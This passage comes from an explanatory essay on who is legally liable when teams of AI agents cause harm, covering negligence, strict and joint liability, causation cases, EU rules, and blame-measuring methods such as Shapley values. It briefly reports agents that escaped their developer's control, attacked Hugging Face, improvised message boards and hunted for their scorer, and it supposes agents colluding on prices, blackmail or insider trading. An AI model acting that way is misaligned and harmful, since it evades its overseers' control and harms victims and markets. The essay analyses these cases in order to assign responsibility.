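| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents, with no meaningful human oversight |

Weinstock told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that if a Pomeranian bites you, you sue its owner, but if a wolf bites you, there is no one to sue. The view that the operator should answer works well for AI agents that have an owner, as a Pomeranian or a pit bull does, but it offers little to someone harmed by an agent that has none.

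Farrar gives the July attack as one version of the wolf scenario, but this confuses losing control of agents with having no operator who can be held liable. OpenAI lost control of its agents, yet everyone knew whose they were, and California sued the company about four months later. In terms of liability, they were more like escaped pit bulls. A better example of a wolf would be a group of agents whose operator is anonymous, or a group that keeps running on its own earnings after its operator has gone bankrupt.

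### Harm that the operator could not foresee

An operator can test each of its agents separately, find nothing wrong, and still be surprised by what they do together. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes the difficulty for courts when the user may not have fully chosen the path that led to the harm and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it.

The taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". It compares autonomous AI to a child. An adult whose carelessness made it possible for a child to do harm is usually still liable, even if the child acted deliberately.

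The defence therefore depends largely on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of act. It was foreseeable that agents trained and tested on breaking into computers might break into the wrong one. Hardly anyone would have predicted the message board or the hunt for the scorer. But OpenAI's researchers had already seen its models improvise such boards, so even a fairly narrow description might not have protected the company. The defence should also get weaker over time, because every published incident makes the next one easier to foresee.

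Some harm will still come as a surprise. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure very hard to predict. If nobody was at fault, the victim bears the loss. In the taskforce's words, quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), "the risk of harm lies where it falls". Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement is appropriate for agents whose behaviour is so unpredictable.

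The usual reply is strict liability, under which the victim would have to prove that the operator's agents caused the harm, but not that the operator was careless. An operator that took every reasonable precaution would still pay. The court also wouldn't have to decide what counts as reasonable supervision of 300 agents, which nobody really knows yet.

Strict liability would affect how many agents companies run as well as how carefully they run them. Under negligence, a careful operator pays nothing for the accidents that its precautions fail to prevent, so it has little financial reason to ask whether a task is worth the remaining risk. Under strict liability it pays for those accidents too, and might decide to leave the task to a person. But it might also give up some useful work, especially if insurers cannot estimate the risk well enough to offer cover at a reasonable price.

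Existing strict liability rules do not cover most operators. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but pure software probably does not count as a product. The Law Commission is reviewing this. Gabison and Xian suggest two ways American courts might impose similar liability. Courts could classify the use of groups of agents as a risky activity, as they do with handling dynamite. Or, if a system is too complex for anyone to explain what went wrong, they could infer carelessness from the harm, which in practice turns negligence into strict liability.

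Another option, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses, is a new law based on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does. According to the paper, a weakness of this idea is that a user may not know an agent is dangerous if it has never behaved dangerously before, and may escape liability for that reason. But the Act doesn't require proof that a particular tiger has attacked someone before, because tigers as a species are dangerous. Legislators could similarly decide in advance that certain kinds of system are dangerous, such as any group of agents that can move large sums of money without approval.

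### Blaming the developer, or the nearest employee

Even if the operator and the developer are both easy to find, they may blame each other, and both arguments may be right. The operator can argue that it received a faulty model and had no way to inspect it. The developer can reply that it sells a general-purpose model and could not have known that someone would connect fifty copies of it to a bank account.

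A patient could be left with no successful claim against either the doctor or the developer. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers a doctor who reasonably relies on an AI tool that turns out to be wrong. The claim against the doctor fails because the doctor was not negligent. The patient might then sue the developer, but strict product liability probably does not apply if the tool is only software. A negligence claim may fail too, since the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models are in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses. In a hospital, the non-delegable duty should fill this gap, but most other operators have no such duty. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (December 2026) concluded that important gaps in liability still remained, especially for model developers.

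Economists often argue that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Gabison and Xian note that this may favour suing the supplier, because users often can't detect a defect in an agent, let alone fix it. That seems right if the planner misreads numbers because of a flaw in its model, which the developer could correct for every customer at once. But the developer did not decide to leave out the checker or let the payer send $90,000 without approval. The more the harm comes from how the agents were combined, the stronger the case against whoever combined them, usually the operator.

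A sensible compromise is to let the victim sue the operator and let the operator recover what it can from the developer, as the NHS trust can. The operator can recover money this way only if its contract with the developer allows it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* warns that a company may be unable to pass its liability back to its suppliers, and will then have to bear the difference. The victim still gets paid if the operator has the money.

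Inside the operator, blame may fall on whichever employee was closest to the agents, even if that person had little control over them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

The rules on vicarious liability may make this worse. Because an English company cannot be vicariously liable for its software, a victim using that route has to show that one of its employees was careless, and the nearest employee is an obvious target. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who use chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer. This is good advice for a doctor with one chatbot, but it would not help someone who was supposed to be supervising hundreds of agents like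 the Hugging Face attackers. Gabison and Xian note that a human supervisor may communicate only with the agent at the top and never see what the others do.

The employer will often pay the damages, but the employee supervising the agents can still lose a job or a professional licence. It would be fairer to ask first whether one person could realistically have followed what the agents were doing, and whether the company had provided a way to stop one agent without stopping the rest. If not, the negligence was probably in how the company set up the work.

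### When the agents have many owners

The view that the operator should answer is most convincing when one company runs the whole team. That company decides which agents to use and how they work together, and it can usually see their messages. If it has to pay for whatever goes wrong, it has good reason to look for failures that arise between agents as well as within them.

The view that the operator should answer is much less convincing when the agents belong to different companies. In the Law Commission's example of two agents that collude on price, each company might have tested its own agent thoroughly, but it could not inspect the other company's agent, and the collusion required both.

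Strict liability solves only part of this problem. A company can no longer defend itself by showing that it was careful, but the victim still has to show that the company's agent caused the loss. That may be manageable with two agents. But if the agents of fifty companies each push a price up slightly, each company can argue that its agent was not a "but for" cause, because removing that agent might make no noticeable difference.

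Making one of the fifty pay for everything would create a different problem. Gabison and Xian observe that making only the orchestrator liable gives nobody a reason to improve the agents working under it. If a travel company's orchestrator hires agents from ten other firms and the travel company always pays for their mistakes, those firms have little reason to make their agents safer. The travel company could write contracts that make them share the cost, but companies whose agents only meet in an open market may have no contract with each other.

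## The view that all the companies involved should be liable together

If the agents of fifty companies together push up a price, a buyer who overpaid may be unable to show that any one company affected the price. One response is to let the buyer recover the whole loss from any company at fault, and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. Courts have long used this rule when several careless people cause a single injury.

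### Who pays when one company has no money

Suppose the company in the invoice case rents its agents from three firms, and each agent runs on a different developer's model. One firm operates the planner, which enters a wrong account number. Another operates the checker, which misses the error. The third operates the payer, which doesn't ask anyone to confirm before sending $90,000 to an account it has never paid. A court finds all three firms negligent and assigns 50% of the fault to the planner's firm, 30% to the checker's and 20% to the payer's. By then the planner's firm is insolvent and can pay nothing.

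Under proportionate liability, each firm owes only its own share. The victim collects $27,000 from the checker's firm and $18,000 from the payer's firm, and never recovers the other $45,000.

Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole $90,000 from either solvent firm. If it collects from the payer's firm, that firm can claim contribution, which is reimbursement from the other wrongdoers for their shares. It recovers $27,000 from the checker's firm but none of the $45,000 owed by the planner's firm, which is insolvent. The payer's firm therefore bears $63,000, or 70% of the loss, although it had only 20% of the fault.

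Some laws soften this by dividing the share of a wrongdoer who cannot pay among those who can, in proportion to their fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how American jurors divide fault for harm involving AI, find that this approach is much more common in modern American law than dividing the share equally. They cite a California case in which one of three wrongdoers could not pay, so the shares of the other two rose from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

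| Rule | Victim recovers | Checker's firm pays | Payer's firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $45,000 | $27,000 | $18,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share divided by fault | $90,000 | $54,000 | $36,000 |
| Joint and several, payer's firm absorbs the missing share | $90,000 | $27,000 | $63,000 |

The rules therefore differ mainly in who bears the risk that a wrongdoer cannot pay. Proportionate liability puts it on the victim, and joint and several liability puts it on the other wrongdoers. The main argument for joint and several liability is that the victim did nothing wrong.

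Many American states compromise by holding a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%. Neither solvent firm in the example would reach it. This rule works poorly for large groups of agents, because the average share of fault shrinks as the number of operators at fault grows. With fifty operators at fault, the average share is 2%.

Joint and several liability also helps a victim who cannot find everyone involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that the technical standards that let agents communicate can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A victim who can identify only two of ten operators could still recover full damages from those two, who would then have a strong reason to find the other eight.

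Legislators have adopted both joint and proportionate liability. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when an automated decision leads to a discrimination claim. Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate liability for negligence but make exceptions for toxic pollution, which, like harm from a group of AI agents, often has many contributors.

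### When no single company made the difference

Joint and several liability determines how much a victim can collect from a company that is already liable. The victim must first show that the company's carelessness caused the loss, and the "but for" test can defeat the claim at that stage.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce points to the principle of material contribution to damage, which underlies its example of two waste plants that pollute a river. Both plants pass the "but for" test if the harm required pollution from both, but neither passes if the pollution from either plant alone was enough to cause it.

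Now suppose that three plants each discharge 60 units of waste and the harm begins at 100. Removing any one of them still leaves 120 units, so none passes the test, although none could have done the harm alone. Mishcon de Reya describe this situation when they write that the principle applies if no contribution was necessary or sufficient for the harm. Two equal polluters cannot create it unless the river is already dirty, but large groups of agents easily can. If fifty trading agents sell at once and any forty would have caused a crash, no single operator could have prevented it by withholding its agent.

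Lawyers who summarise the taskforce's statement describe the principle slightly differently. Mandagere writes that the damage must be such that it would not have occurred without the wrongdoers' collective action. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) refers to a harm that "would have occurred in any event". The two are compatible if "in any event" means without one particular wrongdoer's contribution, rather than without all the contributions.

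Mandagere also limits the principle to cases with several wrongdoers, but the leading case, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), involved only one. A foundry worker developed a disease after inhaling silica dust from two sources, and his employer was to blame for only one of them. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust it should have prevented had helped cause the disease. This matters for groups of agents because one careless operator's agent will often cause harm in combination with the agents of careful operators.

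The victim must still prove an actual contribution. *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State* (Davison, 2026) dealt with 23 claims over care home residents who died in the first wave of Covid-19. The families blamed both the homes' own precautions and government policies that did not require homes to isolate new residents without symptoms. They could perhaps show that these failures put more virus into the air, but accepted that they could not show whose virus had infected anyone. The judge, Master Davison, dismissed the Covid-19 claims without a trial. He reasoned that more virus in the building raised the risk of infection, but that raising the risk of a disease does not amount to contributing to it.

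A victim of AI agents could easily have the same difficulty. Suppose a careless operator's agent posts a hospital's password on a shared message board, and another company's agent later breaks into the hospital's computers. The hospital has to show that the intruder used that password. It may be able to do so in an afternoon if the logs are complete, but otherwise it can show only that the post made a break-in more likely.

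If the victim succeeds, the amount each operator owes depends on whether the harm can be divided. According to the law reporters ICLR, the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* that anyone who materially contributes to an indivisible injury is liable for all of it. The harm from the $90,000 payment is probably indivisible, because the money either goes to the wrong account or does not. But if fifty agents each add ten cents to a price, a court could hold each operator liable for only the ten cents its agent added.

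The Court of Appeal has also said, in a decision summarised by LexisNexis, that judges should try the "but for" test first and turn to material contribution only if that test gives no answer for either side. Taken literally, this would exclude version B of the invoice case, because the test does give an answer there, namely that neither mistake made a difference. The taskforce seems to want the principle to cover that kind of case, but until a court decides one, operators can argue that it doesn't.

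### When proof is impossible

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords created a more generous exception. Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Scientists could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer. The court held that the workers could win by showing that an employer had materially increased their risk.

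The exception has strict conditions, including that the defendant's wrongdoing increased the risk to this particular victim, that the injury resulted from that kind of risk, and that the exact cause is inherently impossible to prove. To illustrate the last condition, Davison imagines a mesothelioma patient whose entire working life is on camera. Even with the recordings, nobody could tell which fibres caused the cancer. The Covid-19 families, by contrast, lacked evidence that might have existed.

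Most disputes about AI agents look more like the Covid-19 cases. An operator can record every message its agents send, so when a log is missing, the problem is usually a lack of evidence. The harder problem is that even a perfect log does not show what the agents would have done if one message had been different. Mandagere reports the taskforce's suggestion that a court might approach causation differently when this kind of proof is impossible.

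But experts can often run the agents again. A&O Shearman notes that the taskforce expects experiments, including simulations with different inputs or safeguards, to help prove causation. Suppose an expert runs a group 1,000 times with the careless operator's agent and 1,000 times without it, and the group fails 900 times with the agent and 100 times without it. If the agent never prevents a failure, it made the difference in about 800 of the 900 failures, or 89%. An English court requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, so this victim could pass the ordinary test.

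The Fairchild exception would therefore matter mainly when nobody can repeat the events, perhaps because a developer has withdrawn the model or the market has changed. A&O Shearman say courts have never applied it outside personal injury. It also does not always lead to full compensation. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each defendant's liability to its share of the risk, and Parliament restored joint and several liability only for mesothelioma.

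### Hunters, drug companies and partners in a plan

American courts have developed other ways to help victims who can't identify the wrongdoer. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye, but he could not show whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the shot, and since neither could, both were liable for the injury. Under this rule, called alternative liability, the victim must show that every defendant was careless towards him and that one of them caused the harm.

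The rule would suit a case in which two operators' agents share a login, both carelessly enter account numbers, and one of those entries sends the money to the wrong account. It also sensibly puts the burden on the companies that hold the logs. It does not suit a failure that required both agents, because the victim does not then need to work out which of the two caused the loss. The rule would also become less fair as the number of operators grew. If one of fifty careless operators caused the loss, each would have only a 2% chance of being the one who did, other things being equal.

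*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) dealt with a larger group, the roughly 200 companies that had made DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. The drug harmed some of the daughters of the women who took it, and decades later the daughters could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. The Supreme Court of California let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay according to its market share unless it proved that it could not have supplied those pills.

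Market-share liability works best when the products are interchangeable, as DES pills were. Copies of one model are less interchangeable because operators give them different instructions, tools and permissions, and those differences may be what made one copy dangerous. It is also unclear how to measure market share, since an operator with 1% of the agents might send 30% of the messages. If the fault lies in a model that all the agents share, the victim already knows which developer to sue.

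Concerted action covers people who pursue a wrongful plan together, or who knowingly give substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing. Each is liable for the resulting harm, even if another person directly caused it. For example, a driver who agrees to take part in an illegal street race can be liable for an injury that another racer causes.

AI agents may have a plan when their operators do not, which makes it difficult for victims to hold the operators liable together. Blycha and colleagues raise the possibility that agents from different organisations will cooperate in blackmail, price-fixing or insider trading. If humans had assigned one another tasks on a message board, the messages would be excellent evidence of a plan. But an AI agent is not a legal person, and the law is unsettled on whether its agreement counts as its operator's. Nor would it be enough to show that the operators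 used the same model. In *Sindell*, the court refused to find concerted action merely because drug companies had copied one another's formula and relied on one another's tests. A victim would have a much stronger case against an operator that read the messages, understood the plan and let its agents continue.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has gone furthest towards making companies liable together for defective software. Its revised product liability rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

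The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable.

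Parts of the directive fit groups of agents well. A court assessing a product's safety should consider the foreseeable effects of other products on it, and the directive gives a smart home as an example. Suppose one company's agent controls a boiler and another's buys electricity when it is cheap. If the two agents together foreseeably overheat the house, either could be defective even though it passed every test alone. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, which might help someone harmed by one of many identical agents.

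However, the directive would not compensate the company in the invoice case, because it covers only human beings and excludes purely financial loss. It also excludes damage to property used only for work. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is not covered either, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. The family in the overheating case could claim for the damage to their home, but traders whose agents crashed a market would need another legal basis for a claim.

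Joint liability under the directive still requires each company to be liable in its own right. If the boiler's agent is defective and the electricity agent is not, only the boiler agent's company pays. Under the directive, a manufacturer also does not consent to a connection with another company's service merely by making it technically possible. Two agents that happen to interact online therefore remain separate products, and neither company is liable for the other's agent.

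### How jurors move blame away from AI companies

Proportionate liability depends on someone dividing the fault sensibly, and in the United States a jury often does this. Nguyen and colleagues tested how 199 Americans, recruited online, divided fault. Each participant read two of four stories in which an AI system contributed to harm: a fake kidnapping, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of important data.

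The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, the participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and could then change the percentages.

About 36% of the participants blamed the AI system in at least one story. When they could no longer do so, they assigned more fault to the user, the victim or both in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), rather than moving its whole share to the company. Much of this happened because participants raised everyone's share in proportion. After the researchers adjusted for that, the user or the victim still received extra fault in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

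Participants reassigned the AI's share in different ways when it was removed from the list. Three of them had first given 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the whole 15% to the company. Another scaled up the other three shares. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell.

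Suppose the loss is $100,000 and the user has no money. Under proportionate liability, the victim recovers $55,000 based on the first participant's answer and $30,000 based on the third's. Under joint and several liability, the victim recovers $90,000 and $75,000, because the companies also pay the user's share. This protects the victim when more of the fault is assigned to a user who can't pay, but the victim still bears any share assigned to them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

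They also looked for signs that jurors would invent fault to get the victim paid. Rules with a threshold tempt jurors to do this because a small change in the percentage of fault can greatly change the payment. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold after participants learned about such a rule, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Participants whose answers did cross rarely gave the money as their reason. One raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, the point at which it would owe everything, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the story.

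The experiment is good evidence that people do not automatically pass an AI system's blame to the company behind it. It is weaker evidence about groups of agents, since each story had one AI system and one company. The participants also did not deliberate together, as real jurors would.

### Small firms, rich targets and accidents without a culprit

The obvious objection to joint and several liability is that it can make a firm pay for other people's mistakes. In an extreme example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss, one defendant is 1% at fault and another is 98% at fault. If the defendant who is 98% at fault cannot pay, the other may owe $99,000. A start-up that runs one minor agent in a large group could go bankrupt as a result.

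Dividing the missing share by fault does not help if nobody else is left to share it. Insurance would help more. Motor insurers in Britain fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, and operators of AI agents could fund something similar. The EU directive offers small software makers limited protection, because a manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree by contract not to claim against them. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proposal may slow innovation by smaller companies but think stronger incentives for safety are worth it, though they did not measure either effect.

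A second worry, probably justified, is that victims will sue whichever company has the most money, however small its part in the harm. That company still pays only if a court finds it at fault. The experiment gives some evidence that jurors do not readily invent fault, but participants were not told how much money anyone had, so it provides little evidence about whether jurors would treat a rich defendant fairly. A company can often protect itself by refusing to work with uninsured operators, but this is hard in an open market, where an agent may not know who operates the agent it is dealing with.

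I think the objection about accidents without a culprit is more serious.

Joint and several liability shares out a debt among wrongdoers, but there may be no wrongdoer in a cascade of agents. Suppose one seller's agent always prices a medicine 1% below its only competitor, and the competitor's agent always charges 25% more than the first because its owner has a better reputation. Neither rule is strange by itself, but together they multiply the price by about 1.24 each round, so after ten rounds the medicine costs more than eight times as much.

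A victim's lawyer would reply that both sellers should have set a maximum price. That may well be right, and it becomes more convincing each time such a cascade makes the news. Many accidents that seem blameless will turn out to involve a missing limit or alarm. But where every operator took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the loss with the victim, however many companies the victim sues. Only strict liability or a compensation fund would change that.

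### What contracts between the companies mean for outsiders

Companies that build a system together usually decide in advance who will pay if it fails. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way of allocating liability within an AI supply chain, although no company can see the whole chain. Such a contract normally binds only the companies that signed it, so two operators cannot use one to stop an outsider from suing them.

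Their contract can still affect the stranger indirectly. If it gives one firm the job of verifying account numbers, the others may argue that they reasonably relied on that firm and were not careless. English courts are also reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial loss, and they have sometimes treated a chain of contracts as a reason not to add a duty that the parties left out. These limits could defeat many claims over agents that trade or make payments before a court considers whether the firms share liability. By contrast, a company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the EU directive.

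A contract between the victim and one defendant can also leave another defendant paying more. Suppose the victim in the invoice case had agreed to limit its claims against the checker's firm to $10,000. Under Britain's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the payer's firm could then recover no more than $10,000 from the checker's firm. With the planner's firm insolvent, the payer's firm would bear $80,000 of the $90,000 loss.

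The law is less clear when every operator in a marketplace for agents accepts the same terms limiting liability for anything the agents do to one another. Those terms would probably bind the operators. But an operator's customer who lost money and never saw the terms would argue that they are irrelevant. The operators would reply that nobody could run such a marketplace if outsiders could ignore its rules. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments.

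## The view that each agent should answer for its own part

The view that each agent should answer for its own part holds that someone should work out how much each agent contributed to the harm, then correct it, restrict it or trust it less in proportion. Making companies pay does not show which agent needs repair. If the payer's firm covers the whole $90,000 and then retrains its payer, the planner will go on entering wrong account numbers.

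### Why correction has to reach the right agent

A correction works only if it is made to the part that failed. In version A of the invoice case, the company can make a repeat less likely by fixing the planner or the checker. Changing the payer would not help, because it carried out its instructions correctly.

Blaming the whole team can also make things worse. Suppose a team of ten agents fails in a fifth of its runs because of one bad member, and the operator penalises all ten after every failure. The nine good agents are then penalised in a fifth of their runs for work they did well, and if they are still learning, they may get worse at it.

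Blaming software usually achieves little, except in training. In reinforcement learning, developers score what a model does and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A low score changes the model whether or not it understands why, so if one agent is scored for another's mistake, training changes the wrong agent.

OpenAI may have been right to withdraw its research model after the attack on Hugging Face, since nearly all the attackers ran on that model. But in a team whose members run on different models, withdrawing every model would remove sound agents along with the faulty one.

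In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) reaches a similar view from promise theory, which studies what independent agents can commit themselves to do. Its basic rule is that no agent can make a promise on another's behalf. An agent can also refuse what another agent sends it, so Burgess holds the receiver responsible for accepting it. The checker would answer for approving the planner's number, and the payer for acting on it. This is a good reason to build agents that check what they receive, but it is hard on a payer that cannot check. Burgess leaves the owner with ultimate responsibility, and expects investigators to divide responsibility among several agents more often than they find a single culprit.

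### Four ways to measure an agent's part

To divide responsibility, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if one or more agents had acted differently. Lawyers, computer scientists and economists have developed several ways to do this.

The simplest is the lawyers' "but for" test, which gives only a yes or no. In version B, it gives a no for both mistakes.

In 2004 Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes or no with a number. They consider a candidate who wins an election 11–0. No single vote made a difference, but any one of them would have become decisive if five of the others had gone the other way. They define an agent's degree of responsibility as

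1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this agent. Each voter has a degree of 1/6 in the 11–0 election. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of the six would have had a degree of 1. An agent that is not a cause at all has a degree of 0.

Lawyers have their own remedy for the same problem, the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. It counts a mistake as a cause if the mistake was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm, so both mistakes in version B are causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the theory behind the formula.

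The difference reward comes from research on training groups of agents. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces it to work that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer published in 2001. For each agent, it is

G(what all the agents did) − G(the same, except that this agent takes its default action)

where G is the team's result, such as the money it makes or loses. The default is whatever action the designer chooses for comparison. An agent cannot affect the part after the minus sign, so anything it does to raise its own difference also raises the team's result. This makes the difference a safe thing to reward.

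The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. To apply it to a loss, imagine that the agents make their mistakes one at a time. Each agent is responsible for whatever its mistake adds to the loss at that point, and its share is the average of this amount over every possible order. As a formula, the share of agent i is

the sum, over every group S without i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

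Here n is the number of agents, |S| is the number in the group S, and v(S) is the loss if only the agents in S make their mistakes. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller positive whole number, so 3! is 6, and 0! is 1 by convention. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the agents in which only the agents in S come before agent i.

According to *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), this division is attractive because agents that contribute equally get equal shares, an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the shares add up to the total. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) restates a theorem that only this method divides the total exactly, gives equal contributors equal shares, and bases each agent's share only on what that agent adds,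 never lowering the share when that amount rises.

### The invoice case measured four ways

For the invoice case, take the default to be doing the job correctly. The table gives differences and Shapley shares as amounts of loss.

| | Passes "but for" test | Degree of responsibility | Difference | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: planner | Yes | 1 | $90,000 | $45,000 |
| Version A: checker | Yes | 1 | $90,000 | $45,000 |
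| Version A: payer | No | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Version B: planner | No | 1/2 | $0 | $45,000 |
| Version B: payer | No | 1/2 | $0 | $45,000 |

In version A, neither mistake alone costs anything, because a working checker would catch the planner's mistake, and the checker has nothing to catch if the planner makes no mistake. The second mistake therefore adds the whole $90,000. Each mistake comes second in half of the orders, so each adds $45,000 on average. In version B, the first mistake costs the whole $90,000 and the second adds nothing, so the average is again $45,000.

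An operator that charged each agent's supplier for its difference would collect $180,000 in version A, which is double the loss, and nothing in version B. Shapley shares always add up to the loss, so they are much better for dividing a bill.

Shapley shares are less helpful for deciding what to repair. In version A, fixing either agent would have saved the money. In version B, the company would have had to fix both. The Shapley shares are the same in both versions, but the differences show whether one repair would have been enough.

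The measures differ more in larger groups. Suppose again that fifty trading agents sell at once and any forty would have caused a crash. No agent passes the "but for" test, and every difference is zero. For one agent's sale to be decisive, ten others would have to hold back, so each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/11. Each agent's Shapley share is a fiftieth of the loss. The fifty agents' degrees of responsibility add up to about 4.5, not 1, so they shouldn't be read as shares.

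Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where four agents lost points unless enough of them acted differently. The differences added up to more than the loss when one agent's change would have been enough, and were all zero when two agents had to change together. They also tested the Banzhaf index, which is related to the Shapley value but gives every group S the same weight. When two agents were needed, it assigned each of the four agents three eighths of the loss, or 150% in total.

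### How learning systems divide credit

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning faced this problem long before anyone used teams of language models. Their agents often learn from a single score for the whole team, so each agent has to work out what it contributed. The general problem is called credit assignment.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem that can arise when agents are rewarded as a team. In its example, two football players are trained on the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes a better scorer than the other. The weaker player's shots have worse results on average, so that player learns not to shoot and never improves.

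To fix this, they trained the system to express the team's expected score as a sum of separate values, one for each agent. In two-player maze games, this worked better than training the pair as one unit or letting each agent learn alone. But a sum cannot exactly represent either version of the invoice case, because the cost of one agent's mistake depends on whether the other agent makes one too.

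*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) builds on the difference reward. Its method trains a "critic", a model that predicts the team's result from everyone's actions. To assess one agent's action, the method holds the other agents' actions fixed and compares the critic's prediction for that action with its average prediction for all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each. This average, called a counterfactual baseline, removes the need to pick a default action or run an extra simulation for each agent. In battles from the computer game StarCraft, the best agents trained this way were competitive with the best central controllers, which could see the whole battlefield.

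Language-model agents can be lazy too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a pair in which one agent planned how to solve a maths problem and the other did the reasoning. After training, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing or just repeated the planner, and the pair's score on a standard set of problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4. Telling the agents to avoid trivial answers raised it to 75.6.

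One cause was the training formula, which divided each conversation's score by the number of turns. This favoured short conversations, and conversations with a lazy agent were short. So although the reasoning agent contributed little, the developers' formula needed correcting first. A measure that only compares the agents with one another would not reveal this cause.

More recent methods adapt the older measures to language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits an agent with the team's score minus the score without its contribution. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a Shapley-based score for each agent with scores for the whole team and for how well the agents use tools. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which another language model reads the whole conversation and judges who contributed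 what. This takes little computation, but the model's judgment about what would have happened is untested.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to measure what each message contributes to a team's result. If a log contains everything the agents read, a researcher can go back to any message, replace it with another that the same agent might have written, and let the team finish from there. The average result over several reruns shows how much the message contributed. On a two-agent team, four reruns per message ranked the alternatives much more accurately than a critic did. The reruns had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough set of reruns, against 0.29 for the critic. A team trained this way solved 82.8% of the problems on a maths test, against 74.5% for a team trained on one shared score.

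The method gave much weaker results for long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the reruns into two halves and checked whether both ranked the alternative first messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, which is no better than chance, mainly because the first agent's wording hardly mattered in the ten-agent chain. The study tested small models on maths problems, and an agent that posts a stolen password would have a much larger effect. But an early agent's part in a long chain may often be too small to measure with a practical number of reruns, even with a perfect log, and the task is harder for an investigator who has only an ordinary log and no reruns.

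### Blame in a sequence of decisions

In the invoice case, each agent acts once. In longer tasks, changing an early decision also changes what the other agents do afterwards, and it is unclear which agent should answer for that later effect.

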